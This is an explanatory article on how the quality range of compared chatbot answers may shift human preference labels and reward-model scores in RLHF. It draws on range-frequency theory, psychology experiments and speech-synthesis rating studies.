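# How the quality range of compared responses shifts human preference judgments

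## How comparisons of answers become reward scores

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human opinion, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers written by a language model and record which ones they prefer. Developers use these records to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

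Professional raters see each answer in the context of many others. The response pool is all the answers a rater sees, or all the answers from which a dataset draws its comparisons. Its quality range is the difference in quality between the worst answer and the best. A label may depend on the pool as well as on the answer. If it does, a reward score means something different once the models that generated the pool are out of date.

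### From a prompt to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method in three steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

Collecting comparisons starts with assembling prompts and sampling answers to them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and generated answers with 17 language models popular in August 2024. Each prompt got answers from two different models, and three to five annotators judged each pair independently. Other teams show annotators more than two answers at once. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers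 contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36.

A reward model is usually built from a language model. The developer adds a small layer that outputs one number in place of text, then adjusts the whole model until the numbers match the labels. *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 2025 training recipe for reasoning models, built its reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot, and trained it with a single pass through a set of human choices between two answers. The recipe treats the resulting number as a proxy for the quality of an answer.

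In the last step, the chatbot (called the policy) writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from changing too much from its starting point. No human has to read the answers at this stage, so whatever influenced the labels also affects the chatbot through the scores.

### Three kinds of label

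Take the prompt "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" Answer A is "As the days shorten, trees stop making green chlorophyll, and yellow pigments already in the leaf show through." Answer B is "Because it gets cold and the leaves die." A rater could label them in three formats.

| Format | What the rater decides | A possible label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two answers is better | A |
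| Strength rating | By how much the chosen answer is better | A is "much better" |
| Absolute rating | How good one answer is on a fixed scale | A gets 4 out of 5, B gets 2 |

Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer in a pairwise comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, and every answer may be wrong. Strength ratings also record how much better the chosen answer is. The scale in HelpSteer3-Preference runs from "slightly better" through "better" to "much better" in each direction. It has no option for a tie, but annotators can opt out when neither answer is valid.

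Absolute ratings can still involve comparison, even though the rater scores one answer at a time. To decide what deserves a 4, the rater may well use the other answers in the pool as a reference. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many chatbot interfaces are absolute ratings with two levels.

Developers cannot always convert one feedback format into another without losing information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate both answers in a pair on five-point scales and then compare them. They collected both ratings and comparisons because two answers can each deserve a 3 for helpfulness while one is still preferable, and a preference computed from the ratings would miss the difference.

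When raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, the most common practice, according to Lambert, is to train the reward model only on which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Meta kept the strength ratings for Llama 2 and used them to set a margin. The training loss subtracted a number m, larger for stronger preferences, from the gap between the two answers' scores, so a pair with a strong preference needed a wider gap to reach the same low loss. Llama 3 dropped the margin. Absolute ratings are used to train a different kind of reward model, which predicts the rating itself and minimises the squared error. So if the pool of responses changed only how strongly raters said they preferred an answer, most pairwise reward models would be unaffected, but the scores of a model trained with a margin would change.

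### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to numbers, most developers use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores 1 point more than B, exp(−1) is 0.368, so the probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds. At 73%, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. The decisiveness of the comparisons is how steeply the odds rise with the gap, and the formula fixes it through the unit used for r.

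Training fits the reward scores to the raters' choices. The loss for each label is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the choice the rater made. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts A with probability 0.73. Each label for A then pushes the gap between the scores up with a force of 0.27 (one minus the predicted probability), and each label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73. The total forces are equal (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73), so the gap stays at 1. If all 100 people had chosen A, the gap would keep growing until training stopped or some other constraint held it. Real datasets rarely have 100 labels for one pair, so the reward model has to estimate most gaps from similar answers elsewhere in the data.

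*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and judgments of separate pairs are independent. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. The appendix to *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns generated images, states one of them more sharply: a preference depends on the individual quality of each image and not on any interaction between the two, which allows a reward model to score one item alone.

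The formula has no term for the pool of answers being compared, so the score r_A is the same whether the rater has been reading very poor answers or excellent ones. If the pool does affect the rater's judgments, a developer can still fit the formula and the loss will fall as usual, but the pool's influence will be hidden in r_A.

### Three ways a pool can enter a score

Answer A could appear in two different pools. In the weak pool, the other answers are B and similar one-line guesses about the weather. In the strong pool, the other answers give A's explanation and also explain why some leaves turn red instead and how the tree seals off the stalk.

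The pool determines which answers raters compare. In the weak pool, A wins nearly every time, so the reward model gets plenty of evidence that A is better than a guess but none about whether A is better than a fuller explanation. In the strong pool, A often loses, and the labels depend on finer distinctions, such as whether the part about red leaves is worth the extra length. The rater may apply the same standard in both pools. This is distribution shift, a change in which answers and prompts people label, or a reward model scores, while the standard of judgment stays the same.

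Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, writes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals but not subtle differences in truthfulness, and that if the two answers are too alike, the labels become noisy and expensive. The problem recurs during policy training, because the chatbot changes and writes answers unlike the ones people labelled, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

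In judgment shift, by contrast, the comparison stays the same but the person's response to it changes. After a morning of rating answers from the weak pool, a rater gives A a 5 and calls it "much better" than B. After a morning with the strong pool, the same rater finds A a little thin, gives it a 3, and calls it only "better". The rater still prefers A, but in other comparisons the choice itself may change. If A is compared with a longer answer C, a rater who has just read fifty long answers may have come to expect detail, or may be tired of it. Some psychological theories predict such shifts. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, for example, a rating is a weighted average of an item's place in the range and its rank in the pool. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) raised as an open question whether preferences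 shift as people label many examples in a row, while training treats those labels as independent.

A score can also change even when the comparisons and raters are sound. Suppose that on a common scale, answer A is at 1, the other answers in the weak pool are at −2, −1 and 0, and the other answers in the strong pool are at 2, 3 and 4. Win probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so a developer who fits the pools separately can put zero anywhere. If the developer puts it at each pool's average, A scores 1.5 in the weak pool and −1.5 in the strong one, and both sets of scores still correctly predict every win rate within their own pool. The size of a point can also change. If the strong pool were half as wide and the developer rescaled both pools to the same spread, one point in the strong pool would represent half as much quality as one point in the weak pool.

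A set of scores has a zero point (its offset) and a unit (its scale). Because the zero point is arbitrary, Zhao concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". Different reward models may also have different units. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, converts their scores to ranks before comparing them because the score ranges differ so widely.

An arbitrary offset does not matter when choosing among answers to one prompt, because the constant cancels, but it does matter when choosing across prompts. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise*, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the ranking within that prompt unchanged but changes which answers a developer keeps when selecting the top-scoring ones from the whole dataset.

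The scale of the reward scores directly affects training. In the idealised solution that Zhao derives, training multiplies the policy's original odds of writing A rather than B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original policy. With β at 1, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. Doubling the scores therefore makes training change the chatbot's behaviour much more on the same evidence, unless someone retunes β.

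A shift in judgment can produce an offset, as when a rater scores every answer one point lower after seeing better ones. But an offset alone is not evidence that anyone's judgment shifted, because the fitting procedure can produce one on its own.

### What an experiment would have to hold fixed

Would a person give the same label to an answer, or to a pair of answers, if the other answers in the pool were better? Here only those other answers change, while the person, the prompt, the instructions and the answers being judged stay the same.

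Comparing average ratings in an old dataset with those in a new one cannot isolate the effect of the quality range, because the answers themselves differ too, and probably the annotators and the guidelines. A proper test has raters judge the same answers alongside different sets of other answers. It also has to specify whether the comparison pool is the whole dataset or only what each rater has seen. A dataset may contain 80,000 answers of which a given rater sees forty. The unseen answers cannot alter that rater's judgment, although they still affect what the reward model learns and the zero point of its scores. A rater who uses a good chatbot at home also has a pool of answers for comparison that no dataset records. Few experiments vary the pool of chatbot answers, and much of the relevant evidence comes from ratings of speech, colours, sums of money and other material.

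The question matters because models keep improving. HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic released in April 2022, uses answers from models that Wang and colleagues described in 2025 as relatively weak. Their own dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, uses answers from models from the summer of 2024. Fresh labels are expensive. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, and notes that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or an off-the-shelf reward model instead of collecting their own human data.

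*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses prompts from HH-RLHF but does not train on the old labels. It gets every reward from an existing open reward model, with no new annotation. If the pool of answers used to train that reward model influenced its scores, that influence now affects a chatbot whose answers were never in the pool.

How a developer should handle old preference data depends on what has changed. If there is only distribution shift, the old labels are still correct for the pairs they cover, and the developer should collect new pairs from current models. Judgment shift is worse, because people would no longer give the same labels. A response labeled "much better" in 2022 might be labeled "slightly better" today, and a reward model trained on data from both years learns a blend of two standards. If only the offset and scale of the scores differ, the data doesn't need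 relabeling, but a chatbot that averaged 2 points under last year's reward model and averages 3 under this year's may not have improved.

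## Theories of judgment: how a pool's range and frequencies set a rating

In 1947 Harry Helson proposed that people judge each item against an adaptation level, a weighted average of everything relevant they have experienced, including the items in front of them, the background and their memories. An item at the adaptation level seems medium, and one above it seems large, loud or good, depending on what they are judging.

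*Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) illustrates the role of memory with a 1963 study in which people of different ages judged how young or old adults were. Children of about ten put the age that is neither young nor old at 36 on average, college students at 41, and people in their seventies at about 49. Helson's theory could fit these answers by averaging the judges' own ages into the adaptation level.

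For preference data, the theory predicts a fairly harmless shift. A better pool raises the adaptation level, which lowers every old answer's rating by the same amount, so the gaps between ratings don't change.

The experiments that tested Helson's theory and its rivals used dots, squares, lemonade and sums of money, so applying any of these theories to chatbot answers is an extrapolation. Some of their results conflicted with Helson's theory. In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, Parducci describes a gambling experiment that he published in 1968. On each trial the participant turned over one of three cards, won the sum on it, and rated the win from 1 ("very dissatisfying") to 7 ("very satisfying"). All three cards carried the same sum, so the experimenter controlled the winnings. One group won between 1 and 21 cents per trial, with large wins more common, and the other won between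 7 and 27 cents, with small wins more common.

Both groups won 14 cents on average. If people judge wins against the average win, the two groups should have been about equally satisfied. The first group's ratings averaged 4.5 and the second group's 3.4. None of the 30 people in the second group averaged as high as 4.5.

### Range-frequency theory

Parducci proposed that people follow two tendencies at once. They divide the range from the worst item to the best into equal parts, one for each category on the scale, and they try to use each category equally often. When items bunch together, the two tendencies conflict, and the rating is a compromise.

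For an item of quality S in a pool of N items, with ranks counted from the bottom:

- Range value: R = (S − Smin) / (Smax − Smin)
- Frequency value: F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)
- Judgment: J = wR + (1 − w)F
- Rating on a five-point scale: 1 + 4J

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Some papers, including Birnbaum and Rouvere's, apply w to the frequency value instead of the range value, but experimental estimates are typically near 0.5, where the choice makes no difference. If the range value had a weight of 1, only the range would matter, and raters would spread their ratings over the whole scale however narrow the pool. Researchers who run listening tests call this tendency range-equalizing bias.

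Suppose that answers have a true quality from 0 to 100, and that a rater sees one of two pools. The weak pool has answers of quality 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The strong pool has answers of quality 60, 65, 70, 80 and 90. With w at 0.5, the formulas give these ratings:

| Pool | Quality | R | F | J | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| Weak | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
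| Strong | 70 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 2.67 |
| Strong | 80 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 3.83 |
| Strong | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

The rating of the answer of quality 70 falls by 1.33 points when it moves to the strong pool, 0.83 because of the narrower range and 0.50 because of its lower rank. The best answer, of quality 90, stays at 5, so the gap between the two ratings grows from 1.0 to 2.33 points. Helson's theory can't explain this, because under it the two ratings would fall together.

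Ratings from different pools may not preserve the order of the answers. The answer of quality 70 gets 4.00 in the weak pool, while a better answer, of quality 80, gets 3.83 in the strong one. Birnbaum showed the same effect with numbers in 1999. People who rated only the number 9 judged it "bigger" than other people judged 221, but the effect went away when the same people rated both numbers.

Changing the offset and scale of the ratings won't necessarily repair them either. In the strong pool, an increase in quality from 60 to 70 raises the rating by 1.67 points, while an increase from 80 to 90 raises it by only 1.17. The frequency value spreads ratings further apart where answers are crowded, so no linear conversion recovers the original qualities.

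The average rating of a pool is also a poor guide to its quality. Ranks are evenly spaced, so F always averages 0.5, whatever is in the pool. R averages 0.5 plus the distance of the mean from the midpoint (halfway between worst and best), divided by the range. Putting these into the formula for J gives

mean J = 0.5 + w × (mean − midpoint) / range.

Better answers throughout a dataset need not produce higher ratings, because average quality affects ratings only relative to the lowest and highest quality in the pool. Moving from the weak pool to the strong one raises average quality from 50 to 73 but lowers the average rating from 3.0 to 2.87.

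With w at 0.5, the same equation predicts average ratings of 4.5 and 3.5 in the card game, close to the 4.5 and 3.4 that Parducci observed. It also implies that adding something better can make people less satisfied. If the experimenter replaced half of the 21-cent wins in the happier group with 30-cent wins, the predicted average would fall from 4.5 to 4.0, because all the other wins would be lower in the range. Parducci does not report testing this.

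He compiles ten comparisons from published experiments, many of them his own, on money, the sizes of squares, the number of dots, the sweetness of drinks, plain numbers and facial expressions. In every one, the average rating was higher when the items clustered near the top of their range, but an item near the middle of the range got a lower rating, by between 11% and 42% of the length of the scale. On a five-point scale, that would be roughly half a point to a point and a half.

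### Ranks, endpoints and the salary dispute

In the card game, both the ranks and the endpoints differed between groups. A recent argument about pay led to experiments that varied ranks and endpoints separately.

In 2021 Putnam-Farr and Morewedge proposed that people who learn what their colleagues earn compare their own salary with the average and with either the highest salary (if they earn more than average) or the lowest (if they earn less), so that rank itself does not matter. Wort, Walasek and Brown replied in 2022 with inferred-distribution theory, which holds that people remember the mean and the endpoints, infer a normal distribution (a bell curve) from them, and judge a salary by the rank it would have in that distribution. If people judge responses this way, the mean, lowest and highest quality in a pool are enough to predict a rating, whereas range-frequency theory requires knowing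 where the responses bunch.

Birnbaum and Rouvere gave participants one of two lists of 22 salaries for the same job and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how happy each salary would make them. Both lists ran from $40,000 to $52,000 and shared seven salaries, but the others clustered in different places, so that $46,000 was ninth from the bottom in the first list and fourteenth in the second. The second list had a slightly higher mean, about $46,400 against $45,700. If people judged only by the mean and the endpoints, $46,000 should therefore look no better in the second list. The range-frequency formula predicts that its rating will rise from 3.6 in the first list to 4.4 in the second.

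The rating did rise. The ratings from the two lists, plotted against salary, crossed twice, near $44,000 and $48,000, where range-frequency theory predicted. Inferred-distribution theory cannot produce a double crossing because a bell curve does not capture where the salaries on the list cluster.

The result excludes 104 of the 325 participants, whom Birnbaum and Rouvere analysed separately because their ratings followed unusual patterns, such as the same rating for every salary. Of these, 64 were in one condition and 40 in the other, a larger difference than chance would readily explain, so the remaining groups may not have been perfectly matched.

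Their second experiment used four lists of salaries with different endpoints. Thirteen salaries between $42,000 and $50,000 appeared at the same ranks in all four. The lowest salary was either $26,000 or $40,000, and the highest was either $52,000 or $70,000. The formula predicts that the ratings of $42,000 and $50,000 will differ by 4.0 points in the narrowest list and 2.5 in the widest. Among the 500 participants in the main analysis, ratings rose most steeply in the narrowest list and least steeply in the widest, but all the slopes were shallower than predicted.

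This counts against decision by sampling, a theory in which only rank matters. It is weaker evidence against inferred-distribution theory, because endpoints also affect the spread of an inferred curve. Birnbaum and Rouvere concede that a more flexible version of inferred-distribution theory might fit the second experiment. The double crossing is harder to explain with that theory.

How much rank matters also depends on the rating scale. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, report Parducci's finding that the distribution has less effect when there are more categories and more effect when there are more distinct items. Parducci and Douglas Wedell (1986) studied how this effect depends on the number of categories, the number of stimuli and the method of presentation. Schifferstein and Frijters (1992), in *Contextual and sequential effects on judgments of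 sweetness intensity*, also describe the effect as smaller with more categories. They compared a seven-point scale with a continuous line to see what happens without categories.

A finer scale does not reliably remove the effect, though. On 100-point scales, Parducci found only a small effect with five distinct stimuli, but Mellers and Birnbaum found a large one with eleven. People who rate chatbot answers typically have about five categories for a practically unlimited number of distinct answers. If the pattern holds for that many stimuli, the effect on their ratings should be close to its largest.

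Range-frequency theory does not predict every effect seen in ratings. Masin and Busetto tested it alongside Helson's theory and two others in a task with an anchor at each end of the scale, and found an effect that none of the four predicted. An extended version of one of the other theories could accommodate it.

### From single ratings to comparisons

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Within one pool, a better answer has both a higher range value and a higher rank, so J never puts two answers in the wrong order. If answers differ only in overall quality, a pairwise choice should therefore keep its direction whatever else is in the pool. (Menu effects, in which a third option on offer changes the choice between two, contrary to Luce's choice axiom, are a different matter.)

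How the pool should affect the size of the preference is less obvious. The pool might change how good an answer seems to the rater, or only which number the rater uses to report it. Ratings of single items cannot separate these possibilities, so Mellers and Birnbaum used pairs.

They first had students rate the darkness of individual squares filled with dots. Everyone saw the same six patterns, with 12 to 90 dots. Some students also saw five sparse patterns, and others also saw five dense ones. Students who saw the extra sparse patterns rated 12 and 18 dots further apart than 60 and 90. Those who saw the extra dense patterns did the opposite, as range-frequency theory predicts.

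Another 80 students then compared the patterns two at a time, with about twenty students in each condition. Those who judged differences used a scale from −90 to 90 with labels such as "much darker". The order of the judged differences should have reversed, as it had for single ratings, if the pool had changed how dark the patterns looked, but it did not. Pairs that seemed far apart in one pool also seemed far apart in the other, and the darkness values that Mellers and Birnbaum estimated from the comparisons were nearly identical. They concluded that the pool affected how people turned impressions into responses, not the impressions themselves.

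That is reassuring for pairwise choices, but the pool could still affect strength ratings. A rater who says "much better" is judging a gap, and may judge it against the other gaps in the pool. The dot experiment was not designed to vary the distribution of gaps. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) argue from later work that the mix of stimuli changes how people turn combined impressions into responses, as range-frequency theory predicts.

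The formula applies directly to gaps. Five answers make ten pairs. In the weak pool from the example, the gaps run from 20 to 80, and the 20-point gap between answers 70 and 90 is among the smallest. In the strong pool, the gaps run from 5 to 30, and the same gap is tied for third largest. Suppose raters use a strength scale where 1 is "slightly better", 2 is "better" and 3 is "much better", and tied gaps share their average rank. The formula then predicts a rating of 1.2 in the weak pool and 2.3 in the strong one. The rater would call the same pair "slightly better" in the weak pool and "better" in the strong one, with no change in how good either answer seems. A developer who turned these labels into margins, as Meta did for Llama 2, would train the reward model to produce a wider score gap in the second case.

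Whether win rates should also change depends on where random error enters the judgment. Suppose a rater choosing between answers 70 and 90 compares their values on the five-point scale, and each value has random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The better answer then usually wins in both pools, but it wins more often in the strong pool (95% of the time, with a gap of 2.33) than in the weak pool (76%, with a gap of 1.0). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would put the two answers about 2.9 points apart in the strong pool and 1.2 in the weak pool.

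An extension of range-frequency theory to discrimination predicts this kind of effect. It assumes that people classify an item by comparing its position on the range-frequency scale with that of a typical member of each category. In a test, participants sorted squares into two size categories. They could tell the same squares apart more easily when the range was narrower or when the set included more squares of similar size. But they judged one square at a time. The dot experiment suggests that people who compare two items directly rely on impressions that the pool has not altered. If so, a narrow pool would not make them more decisive.

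Some evidence suggests that the pool does change people's impressions. Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, first confirmed that people shift the boundary of "blue" when the share of blue items changes. In a separate task, people judged how similar colours were without naming any category. Their judgments differed depending on whether the colours came equally from two categories or 90% from one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pool only affects how people use response labels, though judgments of colour and of dot darkness may work differently.

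The pool is also more likely to affect pairwise choices when two answers are good in different ways. In a third experiment, Mellers and Birnbaum asked 157 students to compare the size of a circle with the darkness of a dot pattern. This time, the range and spacing of the dot patterns did change the patterns' estimated values. Students seemed to place each pattern among the other patterns, and each circle among the other circles, before comparing the two positions. Work on loudness found a similar effect. When people chose which of two pairs of tones had the larger difference in loudness, without giving any numbers, the range of intensities changed how they matched tones of different frequencies.

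If people judge answers this way, a change of pool could reverse a choice. Suppose answer A scores 80 for accuracy and 50 for tone, while B scores 60 for both. In a pool where accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and tone from 40 to 70, A leads by a fifth of the accuracy range and B leads by a third of the tone range, so a rater who weights accuracy and tone equally picks B. If the accuracy range narrows to between 50 and 90, A's lead becomes half the range, and the same rater picks A. Nobody in these experiments compared chatbot answers, and a rater may form one overall impression without scaling accuracy and tone separately. Still, the prediction that a change of pool won't reverse choices depends on quality behaving like a single dimension.

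### What counts as the context

The formulas require a list of the items in the rater's context. Experimenters usually assume that this list is whatever they showed during the session. In the salary study, that assumption was clearly wrong for many participants, whose own experience of pay outweighed the salaries they were shown. Fifty-seven people gave every salary the same rating, and some who chose 1 throughout commented that nobody could live on so little.

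Birnbaum and Rouvere used people's ratings of salaries to estimate the range they were judging against. Among full-time workers, the estimated range was about $27,000 to $58,000 for those earning under $40,000, and about $39,000 to $69,000 for those earning $85,000 or more. These endpoints depend on an assumed shape for the distribution, and Birnbaum and Rouvere warn against relying on them outside the salaries they tested. But it makes sense that people who earn more would judge against a higher range, and raters of chatbot answers probably differ in a similar way, depending on which chatbots they use outside work.

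The theory does not specify how a person's earlier experience combines with the items in a new session. Birnbaum and Rouvere tried averaging the two cumulative distributions. This fitted fairly well, but they considered two lists too few for a strong conclusion.

Range-frequency theory also does not specify how long an item stays in the context. Its formula gives an answer read a minute ago the same influence as one read last week, unless someone adds a rule for forgetting. Mühlbauer compared the theory with criterion-setting theory, in which a person keeps adjusting an internal standard as new items arrive. Both could predict how quickly the boundary of "blue" moved, so the time course did not show which is right. If raters remember only their last few dozen answers, a developer who changes the mix of answers could shift their ratings within a session. But if raters draw on months of experience,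 their standards may lag well behind the models they are rating.

It is also unclear how raters divide their experience into contexts. Someone who has just read twenty excellent poems may or may not judge a piece of computer code more harshly. The experiment with circles and dots suggests that people keep separate contexts for different kinds of item, but the two kinds in that experiment were easy to tell apart. A rater could judge a chatbot answer against other answers to the same prompt, other answers on the same subject, or everything they have read that day, and each of these contexts gives different values for R and F.

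## Rating experiments: the same item judged in different pools

The closest tests of these theories on machine output come from synthetic speech. Developers of speech synthesisers have listeners rate short recordings, one at a time, from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). Annotators give chatbot answers the same kind of absolute rating. A speech system's mean opinion score is the average of its ratings, and researchers often treat it as a fixed property of the system.

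*Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) tested for range-equalizing bias by having listeners rate the same recordings in different pools. A review cited in the paper likens this bias to measuring with a rubber ruler.

### Zooming in on the best voices

Cooper and Yamagishi began with BVCC, a dataset in which 304 listeners had rated 187 systems from more than a decade of speech synthesis. A few of these systems were actually recordings of real people. They ranked the systems by score and ran four new tests, on the best 50%, 25%, 12% and 6%, reusing 32 of the 38 original recordings from each system. Each time the number of systems halved, the number of recordings per system doubled, so every listener heard about 180 recordings. No listener could take more than one test.

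| Test | Systems | Listeners | Ratings per system | Significant differences among the top 11 | Rank correlation with original scores, top 11 | Largest drop in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 187 | 304 | 304 | 2 | – | – |
| Best 50% | 93 | 64 | 128 | 11 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| Best 25% | 46 | 64 | 256 | 17 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Best 12% | 23 | 48 | 384 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Best 6% | 11 | 24 | 384 | 25 | 0.31 | 1.28 |

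In the original test, nobody gave a 1 out of 5 to any recording from the top 11 systems. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The rating of the system that came last, an entry to the 2011 Blizzard Challenge (a speech synthesis competition), fell by 1.28 points.

Ratings dropped most near the bottom of each pool. Some of the best systems gained slightly, and the biggest gain was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook reader. So the ratings spread downwards while the top stayed roughly where it was, a pattern that range-frequency theory predicts but Helson's theory does not.

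Even in the narrowest test, though, listeners chose high ratings more often than low ones. Cooper and Yamagishi take this skew as a sign that listeners keep some absolute sense of quality. That may be right, since everyone who takes such a test has heard human speech and probably plenty of bad synthetic speech. But the skew is weaker evidence than it looks, because five of the top 11 "systems" were human recordings. If the qualities bunch near the top of the range, a listener with no absolute standard would also give many high ratings.

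### How much of the drop comes from the pool

Some drop would occur even without bias. A system gets into the top 11 partly by being good and partly by luck with its listeners, and the luck doesn't carry over to a new test (regression to the mean). Reporting the largest of eleven drops exaggerates the effect further.

A rough calculation suggests that luck accounts for only a small part of the 1.28 points. If single ratings of a system have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the average of 304 ratings has a standard error of about 0.06. The new average is less precise, because its 384 ratings come from only 24 people. Suppose those people's own averages for a system differ with a standard deviation of 0.7. The standard error of the new score is then about 0.15, and the largest of eleven purely random drops would be around a quarter of a point. The observed drop is about five times that.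 (The two standard deviations are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.)

Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that this system's original score was unreliable, because it came last in both of the narrowest tests. Comparing those two tests avoids the problem, since any error in the original score cancels. The system fell by 0.89 points in the pool of 23 and by 1.28 in the pool of 11, so the narrower pool lowered its score by a further 0.39, with the same recordings and the same number of ratings. That difference is about two standard errors on the assumptions above, which is moderate evidence given that the system stands out because its drop was so large.

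Stricter listeners may also have lowered the scores. Everyone in the new tests was a native English speaker, and Cooper and Yamagishi did not have the new listeners rate the full set of 187 systems. A stricter group could help explain why the largest drop was already 1.05 points in the widest new pool and why the drops did not grow steadily as the pools narrowed. The line they fitted to the drops had a slope close to zero. But stricter listeners should give every recording a lower score, and the scores of the best recordings held steady.

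The rise in significant differences is the more reliable result. Larger samples may have contributed to it in the two narrowest tests, which had 384 ratings per system against 304 in the original, because more ratings make a difference easier to detect. But the test on the best half had fewer than half as many ratings per system as the original and still found 11 significant differences among the top 11 systems, where the original found 2. The smaller sample also made differences harder to detect among all of the top 93 systems, where the number of significant differences fell from 2,400 to 1,823.

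The correction for multiple comparisons is a possible complication. The original test had 17,391 pairs among 187 systems, while the test of 11 systems had only 55, so a correction based on every pair would have been about 300 times stricter in the original. Cooper and Yamagishi don't say how many pairs they corrected for. The correction probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same 25 differences appeared in the tests on 23 and 11 systems, which had very different numbers of pairs.

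One plausible mechanism is that the scale has too few categories. A listener who rates both terrible and excellent voices on a five-point scale has only a 4 and a 5 left for the good ones. Without the terrible voices, the same listener can use a 2 or a 3 to mark a flaw, even if their hearing hasn't changed. For chatbot answers on a five-point scale, this would mean that rating only strong answers gives more information about small differences between them.

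The change in the order of the systems is harder to explain. Range-equalizing bias stretches the scale without reordering the items on it, so by itself it should leave the rank correlation high, but the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.31. With eleven systems, the 0.31 is very imprecise (a 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8), and most of the systems were too close for the original test to separate. The two pairs that differed significantly in the original test kept their order.

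But scores for the 352 individual recordings show the same decline. Their rank correlation with the original scores was 0.52 in the pool of 93 systems and 0.16 in the pool of 11. Each recording had 4 ratings in the wider pool and 12 in the narrower one, which should have reduced noise and raised the correlation in the narrower pool. Perhaps 24 listeners were too few. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a reanalysis of another listening test in which the set of significant differences stabilized only at 30 listeners. Or people may listen for different things once the bad voices are gone, such as intonation instead of buzzing. If the same happens with chatbot answers, changing the pool could alter which answer people prefer, not only how far apart the two seem.

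Ratings of single recordings can't settle whether the range of quality in a test also shifts pairwise preferences. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a pairwise comparison as an extreme case of zooming in and leave it for later work. Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, note that forced choices could in principle avoid some of the influence of the other items in the test.

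### Adding better voices to an old pool

When a developer's models improve, the pool of answers usually gains better ones as well as losing bad ones. Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022), in *Back to the Future*, reproduced that situation with entries from the 2013 Blizzard Challenge. They tested the best example of each of three older technologies alongside four modern neural systems. The older systems scored a full point lower for naturalness than they had in 2013.

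The three kept their order, but as Cooper and Yamagishi point out, a significant difference between two of them disappeared. Adding excellent systems brought the old systems' scores closer together, whereas removing poor systems in the zoom experiment had spread the remaining scores apart. In both cases the old systems' scores fell. Range-frequency theory accounts for all of this, since either change lowers an old system's rank and its position in the range, and the gap between two systems' scores depends on how wide the range is.

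Listeners in 2022 had probably heard much better synthetic speech in daily life than listeners in 2013, so they might have rated the old systems lower even without modern ones in the test. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, an announcement from the research centre where Le Maguer and Harte worked, describes four follow-up experiments that replicated and extended the 2013 challenge. The team found that scores were sensitive to the presence of both lower-quality and higher-quality systems, which suggests that the mix of systems in the test shifted ratings, not only listeners' experience outside it.

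Published scores for the speech synthesiser Tacotron 2 show how this could mislead. Its developers reported a mean opinion score of 4.53 in 2018 and described its quality as close to human speech. A 2020 study reported 4.20, and a 2022 study reported 3.01. Cooper and Yamagishi present these scores as a curiosity and warn that comparing them directly isn't valid. The tests used different listeners, sentences and rating-scale steps, and the versions of Tacotron 2 differed in their training data and vocoders (the component that produces the sound). We would expect such a decline if researchers kept comparing Tacotron 2 with better and better rivals, but with so many other differences, these three scores can't show that this is the cause.

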